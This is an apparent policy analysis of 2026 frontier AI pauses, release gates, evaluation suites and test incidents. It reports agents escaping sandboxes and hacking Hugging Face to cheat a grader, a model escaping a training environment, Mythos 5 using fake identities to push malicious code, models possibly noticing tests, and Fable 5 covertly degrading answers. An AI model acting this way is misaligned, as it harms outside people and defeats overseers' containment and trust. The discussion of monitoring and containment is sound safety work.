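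The test result concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. It halted any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown.

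OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the result, so the result can't have delayed the release by more than about four weeks. Under OpenAI's approach, doubt was enough to trigger the extra controls. A more precise test could have let OpenAI lift them early by showing that Astra was below the threshold, or justified a longer delay by showing that the safeguards were too weak.

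It is less clear that the framework would have stopped anything without the break-in. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. Nolan (2026) reported in July that experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have reached that level. OpenAI had rated one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below Critical. A company that sets the threshold and decides whether its own models have crossed it has a lot of room to continue development.

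Anthropic also had accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a contractor's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for "several weeks". Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, and Fable 5.1 came out the next day.

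Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause only afterwards. It was probably under way in mid-August, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was still arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. Five days earlier, an unreleased research model had escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. OpenAI set no date for resuming. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government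 sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would restart once it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again.

| Case | Cause | How long | Did it restrict the company's own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Nearly 9 months | No |
| Mythos Preview training, February 2026 | Company's own checks | 3 days of training undone | Yes |
| Mythos Preview release, April | Hacking ability | 9 weeks until Fable 5 | No |
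| Anthropic's training tasks, April | Company's own checks | About a month | Yes |
| Fable 5, June | Government order | 19 days | Possibly |
| OpenAI training, August | Break-in and a test result | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes |
| Anthropic training, August | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI training, September | Escape from a training environment | No end date announced | Yes |

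None of the companies gave a commercial reason. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists motives that cynics suspect, such as shutting out competitors, saving money before going public, or hiding a shortage of computing power. Those motives could have made a pause easier to accept. But the summer's pauses closely followed specific accidents, and a shortage of money or computing power doesn't explain that timing.

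### What happens inside the company

A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a roughly 24-hour review of its behaviour. That was six weeks before the company announced the model and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal it even if nobody was using it. METR therefore wants tests during development, better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, and stronger security throughout. OpenAI gives the example of a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to a public website, whereas earlier models had given up.

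Models inside a company may also run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said published safety tests may not represent how companies use their models. Testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, but a model without them needs better containment than the public version, and the models in the summer's incidents lacked it.

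Longer delays before public release could make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that the most dangerous step is letting a model automate AI research inside a company. If that model has bad goals, it can pass them on to its successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be able to fake good behaviour or escape. A long delay also leaves the public and most of government unaware of what AI can do, and concentrates AI's power among a few people.

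The post's tentative advice is not to delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. It takes several objections seriously:

- Delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, especially for biological weapons, where defence is hard.
- Public release lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which speeds up the race. The post considers this plausibly the biggest drawback.
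- Delaying public release could be a first step towards rules on internal use.

The argument is strongest if AI can soon do most AI research by itself. If progress still depends mainly on people and computing power, a few months of private use gives a company a smaller advantage, and the ordinary dangers of release matter more. METR estimated in October that AI had sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times. That falls between the two cases, so the gap between private use and release already deserves attention.

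### Should staff have to wait too?

A fixed waiting period before internal use would address part of the problem. After training a model, a company would isolate it for a set number of days and test it before staff could use it. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a very short version of this. OpenAI's blocking tests for Astra, followed by a period of restricted use, come closer, but the company can change them at any time.

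Under a fixed wait, better tests would lower the risk without bringing the start date forward, as in the testing-time model when the release date is fixed. They therefore wouldn't give a company a head start on a rival. A company that found nothing wrong on the second day would still have to wait, but it could use the remaining time to run slower tests or give outsiders access.

The length of the wait would be hard to choose. At the pace of Anthropic's summer releases, waiting 30 days after training each model would leave its researchers nearly always working one model behind. That seems a heavy burden for a small update, but exempting small updates would encourage companies to describe large ones as small. Training also increasingly continues after a usable version exists, so the rule would need to define when the wait begins.

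Internal use may also help a company judge a model's behaviour. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this but favours starting with work less sensitive than AI research. It suggests that models able to automate most of that research should go to the public first, unless they are too dangerous to release. A waiting period also wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's September escape, which happened in a training environment. A company that waited alone would lose research time to rivals that didn't.

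### Which rules can stop a release?

**Company frameworks.** A company's own rules can stop a release or a training run, as happened with Astra, but only while its leaders accept them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework when it announced the August pause, and the framework already had an exception for when rivals made risky releases. Some rewriting was overdue, since most of the document dated from 2023. Still, any voluntary framework has the weakness that the developer can change it as soon as following it becomes expensive.

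**The White House.** An executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety. The White House Accord of September is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither the order nor the Accord gives anyone the power to stop a release, and Gan similarly reads the Accord as audits without a speed limit. Officials can stop a release with export controls, but when they used them on Fable 5, they had not published a standard that Anthropic could have tested against beforehand.

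**Congress.** Lawmakers were already preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three later proposals that have not become law, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would most clearly tie release to testing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

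The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report on its catastrophic risks, their evaluations and outsiders' role in those evaluations. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer that publishes an alarming report can still release the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state ways to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027.

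Under the EU's AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Act's code of practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5. Much of the Act applies only once a company puts a model on the market, and earlier research and testing are largely exempt.

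| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Can it stop a dangerous model's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, if the leaders agree |
| June executive order | Yes, but voluntary for companies | No |
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary | No |
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, as with Fable 5 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | No | Yes, if passed |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, it requires a report |
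| New York and Illinois laws | From January 2027 | No, they require disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

Better evaluation suites would bring a release forward under only a few of these rules. In California, a developer with a poor test can publish its report as soon as one with a good test can. But under the MONITOR Act, any test that satisfied the regulator sooner would let a developer release a model earlier, and the experience with drug deadlines would then be relevant.

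### Who pays for a gate?

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

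Fudenberg and Koh's model supports that view. When the danger is moderate, firms slow down only if each expects the others to, and a pause that rivals learn about a month later does little to create that expectation. A firm would also lose less by waiting if a gate applied to everyone, because competitors couldn't use the time to get ahead.

**Lost ground.** A national gate doesn't bind foreign rivals. President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" in September, saying that America was well ahead of China and should stay there. A large lead also leaves room for a short delay, at least in race models where a careful leader can still win. OpenAI said its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Yet Astra sold well soon after its August slowdown, which suggests that a company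 can delay for a few weeks without losing its customers.

**Protection for incumbents.** Fixed costs favour large companies more obviously than a monitoring cost of 20%, which grows with the size of the company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April, which a start-up with 40 employees can't do. A revenue threshold like California's protects small firms, but it also exempts any that have a dangerous model.

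Companies can also restrict a model in ways that hinder competitors directly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model was meant to recognise requests to help develop frontier AI and give less effective answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but it didn't remove them. Such limits could slow a dangerous race, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

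Giving a hacking model to defenders first lets them repair software before criminals get similar tools. But the company chooses which defenders benefit, and those it chose include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are hardly the ones that need the most help. Selective access can also exclude people who find problems. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release a few weeks later. Anthropic said it was working to widen access. Whatever Anthropic's reason, other testers may conclude that they could lose access to the next model if they report bad news.

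## Do evaluation suites make models more capable, or cause harm themselves?

Evaluation suites can make models more capable, because developers can train a model on the same kinds of tasks that testers use to measure it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one suite adds. Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, AI models attacked outside organisations and individuals during hacking tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attacks in AISI's tests. Stronger isolation might have prevented those in OpenAI's tests too, but one investigator of that case doubts it will be enough for more capable models.

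### How a test becomes training material

A typical test task consists of an instruction and a grader. The instruction might be to fix a bug in a program, and the grader might be software that runs the repaired program and checks the results. A developer can use the same pair for reinforcement learning, the training by reward that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer:

1. The model attempts the task many times, in a sandbox that contains the tools it needs.
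2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. Training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.
4. The developer repeats this with many other tasks, and drops those the model has mastered.

Developers call the sandbox and its tools a reinforcement learning environment. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people who build or use these environments. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one would drop a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. If all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, the training software can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Tests have much the same requirement, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. So a suite that measures today's models well is also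 good for training them.

Developers can also collect successful attempts at tasks and train a model to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Published tasks might therefore help those companies catch up.

A poor grader causes a different problem by rewarding cheating during training. The interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a training task.

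### Who buys and sells the tasks

Estimates of the market vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing counted only suppliers of coding and computer-use tasks, and Anthropic may never spend the amount it reportedly discussed. Even $1 billion is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

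The tasks may matter more than one would guess from their price. The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent capability gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning, and developers waste much of that power if they lack good tasks.

Specialist start-ups and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing sell environments, and AI companies also build their own. Some suppliers make tests as well, though an employee of one start-up estimated that customers wanted 10 to 20 times as much for training as for testing. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on well-known tests. A supplier that sells both has a reason to make its training tasks resemble its tests, because that would raise its customers' scores.

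Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a suite of 500 would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A government that publishes such a suite saves a frontier developer very little money. The larger effect may be that every developer learns which ability to work on next.

### ARC-AGI-3, March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, a model had a perfect score on one version of the test.

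| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the perfect November score in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% from the same month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

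In the standard setup, every model gets the same basic software and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with the two memory features switched on. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from about 30% to 99.95%.

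None of this required retraining the model. OpenAI's products already offered customers both features, so the higher score didn't reflect any new ability. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison over time, and the best OpenAI score under that setup still rose by 55 percentage points between July and September.

### How much of the rise did the test cause?

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the leading scores only on games it hasn't published, to reduce the risk that models have seen them. But a developer can still build hundreds of games like the 25 public ones.

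Work aimed at a particular test can achieve a lot, as one prize competition shows. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, though the conditions differ. Tufa's entry in an earlier round worked out the games by writing and running code, which the standard setup doesn't allow. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

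ARC Prize paid $37,500 in its first milestone round for the ARC-AGI-3 test, to encourage people to try new ideas. It also describes a "feedback loop" between research questions and advances in capability. Making AI more capable is therefore part of this test's purpose, which is not true of a test for weapons knowledge.

General progress must explain some of the rise too. GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a hacking test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Work on puzzle games alone is unlikely to have produced those results, although OpenAI may have trained the model for those tests as well.

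To help separate these causes, testers could write a second set of games, equally hard for people but different in style, and keep its existence secret. If scores rise from 5% to 65% on the famous test but only from 5% to 50% on the secret one, then about 15 of the 60 points are specific to the famous test and are weak evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

The other 45 points could include real ability gained by practising on similar games, which is what matters for a race. To measure it, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with such games and one without, and compare them on unrelated work. How much training carries over probably depends on the skill. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

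### Safety tests that measure ability

Whether training on a safety test is harmless, or even desirable, depends on what the test measures. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether well-known safety tests measured anything different from general ability.

They first gave each of several dozen models a capability score, calculated as the combination of results on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests that varied most between models. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test, and treated a correlation below 40% as low.

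Many safety tests had correlations well above that. MT-Bench, which scores conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had 62.1%. Researchers commonly used both to measure "alignment", or how well a model does what people want. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these safety tests and present the result as progress on safety.

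The finding is based on models from around 2024, such as Llama 3. It also doesn't prove that training for these tests makes a model more capable. The correlation could arise because better models do better at everything. But a government that funds a new "safety" suite should check that it isn't buying another capability test. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability, and a government could easily make that a condition of a grant.

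Safety can also get worse as training proceeds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Capability and behaviour then both improved in GPT-6 Astra, which never attacked the forbidden target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had often done so.

That improvement could reflect better general behaviour or training aimed at this kind of test. OpenAI was expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. If the habit carries over to real work, rewarding it is a good use of a test, but testers may disagree about whether it has. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved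 better because of their training or because they noticed the test.

### Keeping dangerous tests private

Keeping test tasks secret is one way to prevent models from being trained on them, and it matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. One client wanted a hacking test from EquiStamp that would include software flaws. Publishing those flaws would ruin the test and help criminals. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive gave, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Axios reports that one AI company dismissed the expense and suggested that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would direct the model at other people's systems.

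Test tasks can be kept secret only up to a point. A tester who sends tasks to a model on the developer's computers reveals them to the developer. ARC Prize therefore calls the games on which it tested Astra "semi-private", to distinguish them from fully private ones. Models can also leak tests, as when agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset during the July attack.

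A developer can also learn from a low score alone that its model is weak at hacking, and then write its own tasks to train that skill. Keeping tests private therefore does more to keep scores accurate than to stop models from getting better at hacking.

Testers can keep a test secret and still publish the software that runs it. OpenAI could examine its model's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, which is how it discovered that the standard setup was discarding the model's reasoning. Outsiders are less likely to find such mistakes if everything is secret.

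### When testing itself does the harm

OpenAI's July incident began with a hacking test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no solution. The agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, got around the controls meant to keep them offline and isolated from each other. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other.

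They were trying to cheat. Many already had the right answers, but after reading about the test online, they believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking could not have improved their scores.

AISI's tests differed because it had deliberately given agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could do. As was common practice, it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

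AISI also found mistakes in its own test. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That can't explain all the misbehavior, because some of it occurred in runs with the right instructions.

Anthropic later raised its count of accidents from three to four in the contractor's tests where a mistake had left the internet connection open. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access.

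| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Did agents break through the isolation? | Yes | No | No, the connection was already open |
| Most obvious prevention | Stronger isolation and live monitoring | Limits on internet access | A check of the connection before testing |

### Would better isolation have prevented it?

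Basic precautions would have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic's contractor. They might not have prevented OpenAI's, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Stronger barriers between systems might have stopped or delayed the agents.

OpenAI also missed an earlier chance to act. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access. The staff who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how significant the May finding was, and OpenAI resumed the tests after a partial repair. Clearer rules for reporting such signs might have prevented the attack even without a better sandbox.

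Monitoring might also have worked. OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

Ajeya Cotra of METR and two other outsiders spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra says agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still inclined to cheat. Cotra therefore wants developers to change how models are motivated,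 and favours minimum standards that apply to everyone.

AISI (2026) puts more weight on containment, saying in its follow-up investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A companion paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this with simulations of the same situation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its human targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, so testers can't rely on a model's apparent understanding of the danger.

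Both views can be right. Isolation limits the damage while models still cheat, and better training tasks may lead fewer models to try it. According to OpenAI's findings, rewards for cheating in training may have made its agents more likely to cheat during the test.

### The cost in time

AISI stopped the affected tests on 28 July. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, so the first phase of rebuilding took about nine weeks. Mythos 5.1 came out during that time. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first release for which Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI couldn't have run its highest-risk hacking tests on the new model anyway, because it had paused them.

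Much of this only has to be done once. Afterwards, staff have to justify internet access for each test and respond to alarms. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. That should delay work by hours rather than weeks, unless false alarms are common.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic, which lowers k in the testing-time model. The developer with A = 100, c = 1 and k = 0.2 tests for 15 weeks and leaves a residual risk of 5. If each week of poorly isolated testing also causes one unit of expected harm to outsiders, the total expected harm is 20. If full isolation removes that danger but cuts k to 0.15, the developer tests for 18 weeks and leaves a risk of 6.7, so the total expected harm falls by two-thirds.

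The result changes if the developer has to release after four weeks. Without isolation, the total harm is about 49, with 45 from remaining faults and 4 from testing. With isolation, it is about 55, because the less realistic test misses more faults and the developer has no time to make up for it. AISI hopes to avoid this trade-off with finer controls on internet access, which restrict what agents can reach while keeping the test realistic.
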